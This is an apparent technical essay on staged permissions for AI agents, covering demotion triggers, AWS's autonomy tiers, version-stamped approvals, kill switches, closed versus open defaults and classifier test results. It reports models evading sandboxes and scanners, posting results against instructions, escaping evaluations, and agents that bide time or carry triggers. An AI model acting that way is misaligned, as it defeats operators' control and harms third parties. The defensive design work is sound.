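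Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* gives a more optimistic account of how fast this works. In the model's best outcomes, good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. When the partners can renegotiate as they go, telling good from bad takes longer. That is a reason for a team to fix its promotion schedule in advance and not speed it up after a good first month.

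Raising limits slowly exposes a bad agent only if the agent prefers to act sooner rather than later. Suppose it can cause damage only once before the team shuts it down, and it values the same opportunity next month at 90% of its value now. If its limits double every month, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as acting now, so it waits. If its limits grow by 5% a month, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95 times as much, so it acts now, and the team finds out while the possible damage is still small. A real agent might have a reason to hurry if the team often replaces its models, but nobody should count on software being impatient in the way people are.

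Low stakes can also encourage good behaviour without revealing anything about the agent. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* describes online experiments in which a principal set a task and an agent carried it out. The principal earned more when the stakes started small and grew than when they stayed the same throughout. According to the underlying theory, starting small strengthens the agent's incentive to protect its reputation, which evolves slowly. The early good conduct is useful because the work gets done properly, but part of it comes from the prospect of higher stakes later.

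That incentive would weaken at the volume agent's last promotion, when it has nothing more to gain. The risk of demotion preserves some of the incentive, provided that one bad act isn't worth more to the agent than everything it would lose. An agent that misbehaves only when it encounters a rare phrase or a particular date isn't weighing incentives, so no promotion schedule will make it misbehave early. In both cases, the team has to rely on limits that work whatever the agent intends, and keep them in place even after a thousand nights without an incident.

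## Withdrawing permission: triggers, speed and actions already under way

Suppose the volume agent has been deleting production volumes unattended for three months. On Tuesday morning an engineer has to restore one from the recycle bin, because a server had been using it the day before. The team must decide whether the agent may run again that night and what to do with the deletions already in its queue.

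A permission can end in four ways:

| | What sets it off | Where the triple goes | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Bad results, such as a wrong deletion or a run of rejections | Down one stage or more | New clean runs and a person's signature |
| Expiry | A date | From live to approval | Renewal by the triple's owner |
| Lapsed evidence | A change to the agent or its surroundings | Back to the earliest stage whose evidence the change undermines | Fresh evidence about what changed |
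| Emergency stop | Suspicion of serious harm | Nowhere, because the enforcement point refuses every call | An investigation |

### Why permission should fall faster than it rises

Suppose the agent makes five deletions a night, a wrong one costs $1,000, and each approval costs $4 of an engineer's time. The team needs two days to find out whether the agent has got worse. If it is now wrong 10% of the time, two more unattended nights will cost 2 × 5 × 10% × $1,000, or $1,000 on average. Requiring approval for those two nights would cost $40. So demotion is worthwhile if the chance that the agent has got worse is above 4%, or about 7% if the engineer catches only 60% of wrong deletions.

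One bad deletion can be enough to pass that mark. Suppose the agent used to fail 0.5% of the time, and the team thought there was a 1% chance that its failure rate had recently risen to 10%. A wrong deletion is twenty times as likely at the higher rate, so Tuesday's mistake raises that chance to about 17%.

The same figures support slow promotion. Keeping an agent at the approval stage for two extra days costs $40 if the agent is good, while freeing it from approval two days too early costs $1,000 if it is bad.

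Software can make the demotion, but a person should authorise the promotion. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies this rule to skills that an agent turns into fixed scripts. Work can return from the script to the slower reasoning version without authorisation, but a person must authorise each promotion after seeing what would change. One reason for the difference is that a needless demotion creates a queue of approvals that somebody complains about the next morning, while a mistaken promotion can go unnoticed until a volume is missing.

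Demoting an agent helps only if the slower process that replaces it works. Before a new script takes any traffic, Weber and Taneja check that the version it would fall back to still runs with its model, prompt and tools. For the volume agent, this means checking that an engineer is on duty and knows how to approve deletions. A late clean-up does little harm, but an agent that suspends leaked credentials at night needs an on-call person or a simple script ready to take over.

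### False alarms and looser triggers

The main objection to automatic demotion is that it interrupts good work and leads operators to loosen the trigger. Suppose a company has 60 triples, and its trigger fires wrongly on 2% of nights for each. If one triple a month really gets worse, the operator sees about 36 false alarms that month and one real one. She has good reason to raise the threshold, and the next real problem may then go undetected.

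A team can reduce the interruptions by investigating each alarm before demoting the agent. The trigger could pause the volume agent's deletions for an hour, which does almost no harm, while somebody investigates. If the investigations rule out nine in ten false alarms, about four needless demotions a month remain.

OpenAI arranges its monitoring of models similarly, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A lightweight first screen is deliberately sensitive, which produces some false alarms. A second model reviews what the first screen flags, and an investigating agent then reconstructs the sequence of events. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first screen did not flag, to look for misses.

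Someone still has to decide what happens if the investigation is inconclusive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity that has likely violated a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without this limit, an alert that stayed under investigation for a week would leave the agent running.

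Loosening a trigger is sometimes right, but irritation at frequent alerts is not a good enough reason on its own. The team can keep a file of past failures and replay them after every adjustment to see which ones the new trigger would miss.

### AWS's tiers and the five-point gap

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, gives a complete design for moving agents up and down between tiers. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its latest 50 actions, and the score determines the agent's tier.

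| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score to enter | Score at which it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list | None; every new agent starts here | None |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

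The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). An agent with zero for safety and full marks on everything else would score 80, which is well inside T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum score for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its total. An agent also moves down immediately when injected instructions are detected.

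The post doesn't give a number for the safety floor. When operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, the design caps its safety score at 70, but with full marks elsewhere the agent still scores 94 overall. If the safety floor were 60, the agent could enter T3 despite those rejections.

The five-point gap prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth. Suppose the volume agent scores 73, 70, 73, 70 and 73 on successive nights. With a single boundary at 71, it would change tier four times if it started in T3, and engineers would have to deal with each change. With the gap, it drops to T2 at the first 70 and stays there, because it needs a score of 76 to return.

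The five-point gap is wide enough only if chance rarely moves the score that far. Suppose the score were a plain average of 50 actions, each earning either 100 or 0. For an agent with a long-run average of 75, the score's standard deviation would be about six points, so chance alone could often move it by more than five. If the standard deviation for individual actions were only about ten points, that of the 50-action score would be about 1.4, and a five-point gap would be ample.

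A second rule, that the score must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window, probably does more to prevent switching. At five deletions a night, the volume agent takes ten nights to fill that window. Fifty actions are still a short record for a promotion, as the calculations on clean runs showed.

The system demotes an agent by adding a gateway rule that forbids the actions the agent's new tier excludes. It can also remove a faulty update by redeploying the last version of the agent that passed its tests. In an emergency, an operator adds one rule that makes the gateway refuse all tool calls, typically within seconds.

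The design has two weaknesses for the running example. It keeps one score per agent, so easy deletions in the test account could give the agent more freedom in production. Its injection trigger also matches known phrases, so an outsider who put one in a volume's description might be able to get the agent demoted if the text reached a tool call. Holding that one action and checking where the phrase came from would be a better first response than demotion.

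This is a vendor's pattern, built on products that AWS sells, and the post offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template. It reports no results, so readers can't tell how often the system demotes a good agent or how much damage a bad agent does before being demoted.

### Evidence that lapses

A record of clean runs comes from a particular model, prompt, set of tools and environment. If any of these changes, the record is still accurate for past runs but may not apply to new ones.

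Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between valid evidence, which is genuine and current, and applicable evidence, whose assumptions fit present conditions. Evidence must be both to support a permission. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passed its evaluation in calm markets. During a severe disruption, that evaluation is still valid but no longer applies, so the agent may lose the right to trade on its own even though the agent itself is unchanged.

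How far to lower a triple's permission depends on which evidence the change undermines. The following schedule for a live production triple is based on judgement rather than measurements.

| What changed | Where the triple goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including a new version of the same one | Dry run, then a new shadow run | Every judgement in the record came from the old model |
| The wording of the prompt | Shadow run, or approval if the agent decides a large set of old cases as before | A new sentence can alter unrelated decisions |
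| A new tool that can change things | Dry run | Nobody has seen how the agent uses it |
| The provider's delete call, which now removes snapshots too | Dry run | The agent may choose as well as before, but the forecast effects are wrong |
| The recycle bin, which no longer covers the account | Approval | A wrong deletion now costs $50,000 instead of $1,000 |
| The nightly limit, which is now lower | No change | The agent may do less than its record supports |

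In the recycle-bin row, the agent hasn't changed, but its 598 clean runs no longer justify live execution now that engineers can't reverse a mistake.

Weber and Taneja also treat a move to a new model as a demotion, because it invalidates the comparisons they made against the old one. Zhao and colleagues insist that evidence applies only to the component evaluated, so a data collector's success in production doesn't show that a language model's diagnosis is reliable. By the same reasoning, what the team knows about the deletion counter or the recycle bin still holds after the model is replaced.

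Tests can also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. A team that changes models and reruns its old quarter-end cases should check whether the new model recognises them as tests.

Software has to detect these changes, because people forget to report them. The program that starts a run can compute a fingerprint of the model version, prompt and tool definitions, and the enforcement point can compare it with the fingerprint on the record. In AWS's design, a change to the prompt, configuration or tools triggers tests, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case blocks the release. But the post doesn't describe resetting the score for a new version. If a version averaging 60 replaced an agent averaging 98, and the score were a plain average, the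 new version would take about ten actions at full autonomy before the score dropped below 91, unless it hit the safety floor first.

Agents that keep a memory are harder to manage because they change a little with every run. Shajari treats this learning as a change that may affect permission and must be examined. If the volume agent had to return to a shadow run after every new memory, it would never reach the live stage. A team could instead freeze the memory and update it once a quarter, testing each update as it would any other release.

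### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long a permission can stay live after a change that nobody noticed. The team gives each live permission an end date, and on that date the triple returns to approval until its owner renews it. With a 90-day term, the limit is 90 days. A company with 60 live triples could stagger the dates so that about five come up for renewal each week.

Before renewing a permission, the owner should review recent failures, a list of what has changed in the account, or similar evidence. Otherwise the owner will soon accept renewals without checking them, as tired engineers do with deletions. A caller, workflow and target triple with no traffic for a whole term is probably better left at the approval stage.

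### An order approved under an old version

When a permission ends, some of the actions it allowed may still be waiting to run. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose authority has a version number, which he calls an epoch. The system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the version becomes 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would execute it under a permission that no longer exists. In Shajari's design, the enforcement point compares the order's version with the current one just before the order goes out, and refuses the order because they differ. The order can proceed only if it passes the complete check again under version 42.

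For the volume agent, it could work like this:

1. At 22:00 the enforcement point allows five deletions and stamps each with version 41 of this triple's permission.
2. Two deletions run. At 22:10 an engineer reports a missing volume, the triple drops to approval, and the version becomes 42.
3. The queue sends the third deletion. The enforcement point finds 41 on the call and 42 in its table, and refuses.
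4. The three remaining deletions go to an engineer as new proposals.

The version number goes up whenever the permission changes, including when it widens. If the team restores live permission the next day, the version becomes 43, and an old call stamped 41 still fails. Each combination of caller, workflow and target needs its own number, because if the whole agent shared one, a permission change in the test account would void pending deletions in production.

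Some changes affect one action without affecting the agent's permission. For example, a server may attach one of the five volumes at 22:05. Shajari provides an optional second version number for the facts behind a particular approval, so a change in those facts forces a new check.

If the triple drops to approval after the version numbers are compared but before the action is carried out, the deletion still runs. A database can prevent this by making the comparison and the change a single operation. A cloud provider's delete call doesn't check the company's version numbers, so the enforcement point would have to delay any demotion until it has sent the call. Shajari says that the strength of the guarantee depends on this last step.

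Shajari tested the design in only one domain, simulated trading, using scripted scenarios with a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The scenarios included refusing an order with an outdated version, reducing and restoring the agent's authority, and ignoring changes that didn't matter. He didn't evaluate the stronger guarantees that would close the last gap. The design also works only if somebody or something detects the change and updates the version. His contribution is to connect version numbers to the evidence behind a permission, and he doesn't claim that version numbers themselves are new.

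Jobs with several steps need a rule for stopping halfway. If an agent loses permission to delete a volume after detaching it and taking a snapshot, the volume stays detached, and a server that restarts overnight may fail to find it. The workflow's definition should specify where a run can safely stop and who restores the original state.

### How fast an emergency stop works

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a way to stop the models in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job has an identifier, which it sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop, the software refuses the job's requests, and if Control Room itself fails, it refuses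 all requests.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which reuses recent answers to cope with the number of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this shortcut in 1975. An agent that deleted one volume a second could delete 35 in that time, while a limit of five a night would hold the loss to five. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Detection usually takes longer than Control Room's 35 seconds, which start only after a person or system has decided to stop the job. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a September incident, monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

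CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the underlying program may keep running after the stop, although it can get no more output from the model. A clean-up script that the agent had already started could go on deleting volumes. AWS's emergency rule blocks tool calls but lets the model continue to produce text. A team would do well to have both controls. It should also test them, because TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no count of stops caused by false alarms.

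### OpenAI's pause and partial return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew and then partly restored permission internally. Employees had limited access to an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result publicly. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, which then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran.

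OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Closing the pull request didn't undo its effects, because other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the pull request during an outside evaluation. Withdrawing a permission prevents further actions, but reversing earlier ones requires a recovery copy or a compensating action, and published information can't be recalled.

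Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill if it hadn't timed out. The post gives no counts, and OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the replay is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It had deliberately made the first safeguards conservative and was tuning them to interrupt less, but it published no false-alarm rate.

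In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the pause but objects to its ending. He argues that if a model will evade restrictions to finish a task, monitoring isn't a medium-term solution, because the model's attempts will get better. Patching each new failure leaves the cause in place. OpenAI also retrained the model, so it wasn't relying on monitoring alone, but the restored permission still depended partly on the monitor. If access is allowed because a monitor is in place, a fault in the monitor should end that access.

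In July, other OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives that incident as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had paused research workloads that could run code or reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI had also paused for two weeks one kind of training on models intended for release.

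On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a gap in its network filter. The company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, says its safety case (a written argument that an activity is acceptably safe) had assumed that the model couldn't do this. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-using work with its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. This is a clear case of lapsed evidence, because one failed assumption removed the support for many permissions at once, including those of models not involved in the incident.

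OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

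By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, with monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools. The reviews may go to the company's advisory group, with oversight from a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

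## Closed by default against open by default

Suppose an engineer asks in chat for a clean-up of an account that was opened yesterday. The enforcement point looks up the caller, workflow and target but finds no permission stage, because nobody has set one for that combination. A system that is closed by default refuses the deletions, while one that is open by default allows them unless they match a prohibition.

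Both systems follow any decision somebody has made, so the default matters only for the empty cells of the permission table. There can be many of these. For the company with three callers and four workflows, the account added yesterday created twelve new triples. Under an open default, all twelve became live permissions, except any that an existing prohibition covered.

### The argument for refusing

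Saltzer and Schroeder made refusal by default one of their eight principles in 1975. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers of a large system make mistakes. They overlook some objects and write some rules wrongly.
2. In a closed system, a mistake usually blocks a legitimate action. Whoever needed the action complains, and somebody corrects the rule.
3. In an open system, a mistake usually lets a bad action through. Everything appears to work, so the mistake may go unnoticed.
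4. A closed system is therefore safer while it contains mistakes, and its mistakes don't last as long.

Suppose the team forgot to label the new account as production. An open system might have a rule against unattended deletions in accounts labelled "production". The rule doesn't match, so the agent deletes the volumes, and the team may not find out until a customer asks for her records. A closed system might permit deletions only in accounts labelled "test", so the clean-up fails and somebody adds the missing label the next morning.

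The second premise is the weakest, because people also make mistakes when they write permissions, and a closed default doesn't stop a bad action that somebody has already permitted. PocketOS's token was a permission that was far too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

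The premise also depends on somebody complaining. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the software sends the refusal back to the agent and tells it to look for a safer route. A person hears about it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, unless the agent asks sooner. If a nightly clean-up is wrongly refused twice and then finishes without deleting anything, nobody might complain for months. A closed system for agents therefore needs to send its refusals to a person who can correct the rules.

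Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security reported, consider default refusal at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They also advise teams to collect at least thirty days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms that detect abnormal behaviour. Default refusal doesn't depend on those alarms, so it protects the account while the agent is working and the team is still collecting data.

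### The argument for allowing

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely account for the risk of not granting access. In his example, a user comes in early to print a project proposal and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration file. The administrator isn't there. Normally the user shouldn't edit that file, but refusing access this time means a missed deadline. No administrator would have written a permission in advance for something that happens once.

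According to Zurko's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, he gave a starker case the same year in a workshop talk called "Optimistic Security". On a stormy night, the only bridge to a hospital is down, and the night staff need information that they can't normally see. The system has no way to account for the bridge and denies them access, and the patient dies.

Povey sorts actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable. Questionable actions may be legitimate but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Conventional systems treat them as dangerous. An optimistic system allows and records them, and an administrator later decides whether each was reasonable and undoes it if it wasn't.

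Agents strengthen the case in one respect, because their needs are harder to list. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that new sub-goals appear as an agent works, so a user can't specify every permission beforehand. Rules that inspect only the command also miss its meaning. For example, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project depends on how the project uses them.

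Dangers, like needs, are hard to list completely, and an open system relies on a complete list of them. Wang and colleagues cite a tool that uses a language model to write safety rules. It found only about 71% of the necessary constraints. If each constraint is a prohibition, an open system will allow whatever the missing 29% should have stopped.

People also get around controls that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated check because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions entirely. These figures concern prompts, and Anthropic uses them to argue for replacing prompts with its automated check, but an outright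 refusal gives people at least as much reason to look for a way round. A strict default can protect less than a looser one if people switch it off.

### The conditions Povey attached

Povey didn't propose to let everything through. He started from a model by Clark and Wilson in which users can change data only through approved procedures that keep it valid. He dropped the guarantee that every change is valid and required the following in its place:

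- Each procedure has a second procedure that can return the data to a valid state, and somebody has certified this.
- The system runs only procedures with such a certified reversal.
- The system authenticates each user, who may run only the procedures that an administrator has authorised.
- Each procedure writes enough to a log to reconstruct the action and reverse it, and nobody can alter earlier entries.

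Under these rules, an operation runs only if it has a certified reversal. Povey assumes that people have good reasons for using reversible operations, but his design stays closed to irreversible ones. He therefore disagrees with Saltzer and Schroeder less than the phrase "optimistic security" suggests. Povey thought that financial systems should keep the strict version because of the risk of fraud, and that the optimistic one suited collaborative, urgent work such as health care.

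His prototype, tudo, ran on the Solaris operating system. It intercepted programs' requests to the system, checked them against a policy and saved what it needed to restore any files the programs changed. For the volume agent, moving a volume to a recycle bin would qualify as reversible if a retention rule covers that volume, but emptying the bin wouldn't. Access to information, as in the hospital example, is harder to treat as reversible because no procedure can make somebody forget a record she has read, and the audit can only be used to hold her to account.

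Povey also assumed that most users behave well, that they rarely need to do anything questionable, and that an administrator can repair the damage when they do. Zurko records that the workshop discussed at length whether the technique could handle hostile programs. An agent that has read hidden instructions in a volume's description is close to being a hostile program. Povey's administrator can reprimand or punish a user who abuses the system, but she can only withdraw an agent's permission. Questionable actions may not be rare either, since an agent can attempt hundreds in a night.

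Agents' mistakes may also be hard to undo. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* reports a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software. Of those surveyed, 88% said they couldn't roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems. Some of these companies could presumably reverse an action if they accepted the disruption, but that makes every mistake an open system lets through more harmful.

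### Emergency access that became routine

Many hospitals combine a closed default with an override known as "breaking the glass". A clinician who is refused access can enter a reason and open the record anyway, and the system logs it. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and that in a crisis the need for information outweighs privacy. More generally, *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares overly strict access control to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

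Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital that used such an override. They found that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons staff gave were ready-made or uninformative.

This is a problem for both approaches. The closed rules evidently didn't match the work, so staff had in practice made the system open. But an open system relies on somebody checking the log afterwards, and nobody at this hospital realistically could. As a made-up example, 10,000 overrides a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours to check, or about three full-time auditors.

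Rostad and Edsberg still treated the informative reasons as a starting point for working out what access staff needed without an override. The thesis similarly concluded that access control should follow the processes of care, which correspond to workflows in staged permissions and were missing from the hospital's rules.

A team that gives its engineers an override for the volume agent can use it the same way. If engineers override a refusal for the same triple three times in a month, the triple's owner should have to assign it a stage. To use the override, engineers should also have to enter something an auditor can check, such as the name of the person who confirmed that the volumes were unused, rather than just choose "operational need" from a menu.

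### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how likely a request is to be unwanted and what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the chance that the action is unwanted, H the harm if the system allows an unwanted action, and D the cost of refusing a wanted one. Allowing the request costs qH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − q)D. An open default is better when

qH < (1 − q)D, which is the same as q < D / (D + H).

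Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $20, because an engineer has to find out what happened, get a permission and run the job again. If an unwanted deletion costs $50,000, the open default is better only when q is below 0.04%. If the volumes hold throwaway data and an unwanted deletion costs $100, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

Most systems can also ask a person for approval. Suppose each request costs $4 of an engineer's time, and the engineer accepts every wanted deletion but catches only 60% of the unwanted ones. Asking then costs $4 + 0.4qH on average.

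| Harm from an unwanted deletion | Without approvals, allow if q is below | With approvals, allow if q is below | Ask if q is between | Refuse if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 16.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% and 26.7% | 26.7% |
| $1,000 | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.67% and 3.8% | 3.8% |
| $50,000 | 0.04% | 0.013% | 0.013% and 0.08% | 0.08% |

In the last row, asking is the best choice only within a narrow range. If an engineer misses two in five bad deletions, the average loss is still $20,000 for each one proposed, so it is cheaper to refuse until somebody has properly investigated the account.

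Nobody knows q for an unexamined triple. By the zero-failure calculation, a team would need about 7,500 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.04%, but only 17 to show that it is below 16.7%. The rule can work with a best guess, and six test accounts full of throwaway data provide a decent guess for a seventh. For a new production account, the guess would have to be extremely accurate to justify an open default.

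The value of q also changes as the table fills up. In the first week, most undecided requests are ordinary jobs that somebody forgot to list. A year later, the team has given the ordinary jobs their own stages, and the requests still undecided are more likely to be mistakes or attacks. An open default that was reasonable at first can therefore become unreasonable even though the agent hasn't changed.

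Saltzer and Schroeder's point about noticing mistakes changes the calculation a lot. Suppose the request is for a nightly job, and q is the chance that the job is unwanted. Blocking a wanted job in a closed system costs $20 once, because the first complaint leads to a permission. Allowing an unwanted job in an open system may cost $100 a night until somebody notices. If that takes thirty nights, the threshold drops from 16.7% to 20 / (20 + 3,000), or about 0.7%.

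A refusal sometimes costs far more than $20. If refusing would cost $50,000 and allowing an unwanted action would cost $1,000, the open default is better unless q is above 98%. Povey's night staff are in roughly this position, as is an agent that could suspend a leaked credential at three in the morning. A single company-wide default would be wrong for either the leaked credential or the customer records.

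### What sandboxes and automatic checks have achieved

A sandbox can be open inside and closed at its edge. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. The agent can read and write freely in its working folder, but the operating system stops it from changing files anywhere else. All network traffic goes through a separate program that allows connections only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. Both barriers are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with an open filesystem could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

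In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this or how many of the eliminated prompts a careful person would have refused. The figure shows that a closed boundary can interrupt developers much less than a closed default for each command, but it doesn't measure safety.

The approved routes through the boundary remain a risk. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along network paths it had deliberately allowed. Anthropic still argues for fixed limits on files, networks and programs over relying on prompts or the model's restraint.

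Claude Code's auto mode immediately runs undecided actions that use tools that can't change anything or that edit files inside the project folder. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action.

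The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged, and clears some of it. Anthropic tested both on real tool calls by its employees, real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for, and artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
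|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first pass alone behaves more like a closed system, and the two passes together behave more like an open one. Out of 200 harmless actions, the first pass alone would block about 17, and the two together would block about one. If a wrongful block costs $20, the decision rule favours the first pass alone when q is above about 0.03% for a $50,000 mistake, or above 13.5% for a $100 one. A wrongful block in Claude Code usually costs much less than $20, because the agent tries another way. This lowers both thresholds and favours the stricter setting, at least for actions that could do serious harm.

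The 17% is based on only 52 excessive actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that found a much higher rate. The test used 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed (20%).

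BestHub's totals also imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets those actions through without a check, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them. Another Claude model judged which actions were dangerous, with some human verification, and the scenarios seem designed to be ambiguous, so the 81% figure doesn't describe everyday use. But asking an agent to clean up unused volumes is very similar to those scenarios.

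Anthropic's later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of work people do in each mode.

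Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks at all, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so almost all the resistance came from the models. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of how much automatic checks help. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At that lower rate, an attacker with many attempts would still get through.

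### What companies and products choose

Companies tend to agree with the argument for closed systems but not build them. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most prioritized restricting AI's access over trying to foresee every danger. But when they named their two main controls, about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI, outside containment, and human oversight were all near the top.

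The survey came from the security company Illumio, according to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so the result suits its business. Raghu Nandakumara, its vice-president for industry strategy, blames friction, because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says companies plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but "that day rarely comes". Report-only rules tend to stay in place for much the same reason.

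The survey also suggests that many of these companies aren't ready for an open default. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, which is one of Povey's conditions.

A list of permissions also needs maintenance after it is written. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that among companies that limit their agents' outside connections to an approved list, 49% have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. The other companies' lists may still include tools that nobody uses or trusts any longer. Cequence, which co-sponsored the research, sells software for checking what agents are authorised to do.

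Most published defaults fall between closed and open. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent product that checks prohibitions first, then permissions, then rules that require confirmation. If none of them applies, the result depends on the session's safety mode. The table compares three of Docker's settings with Claude Code's default before and after August 2026.

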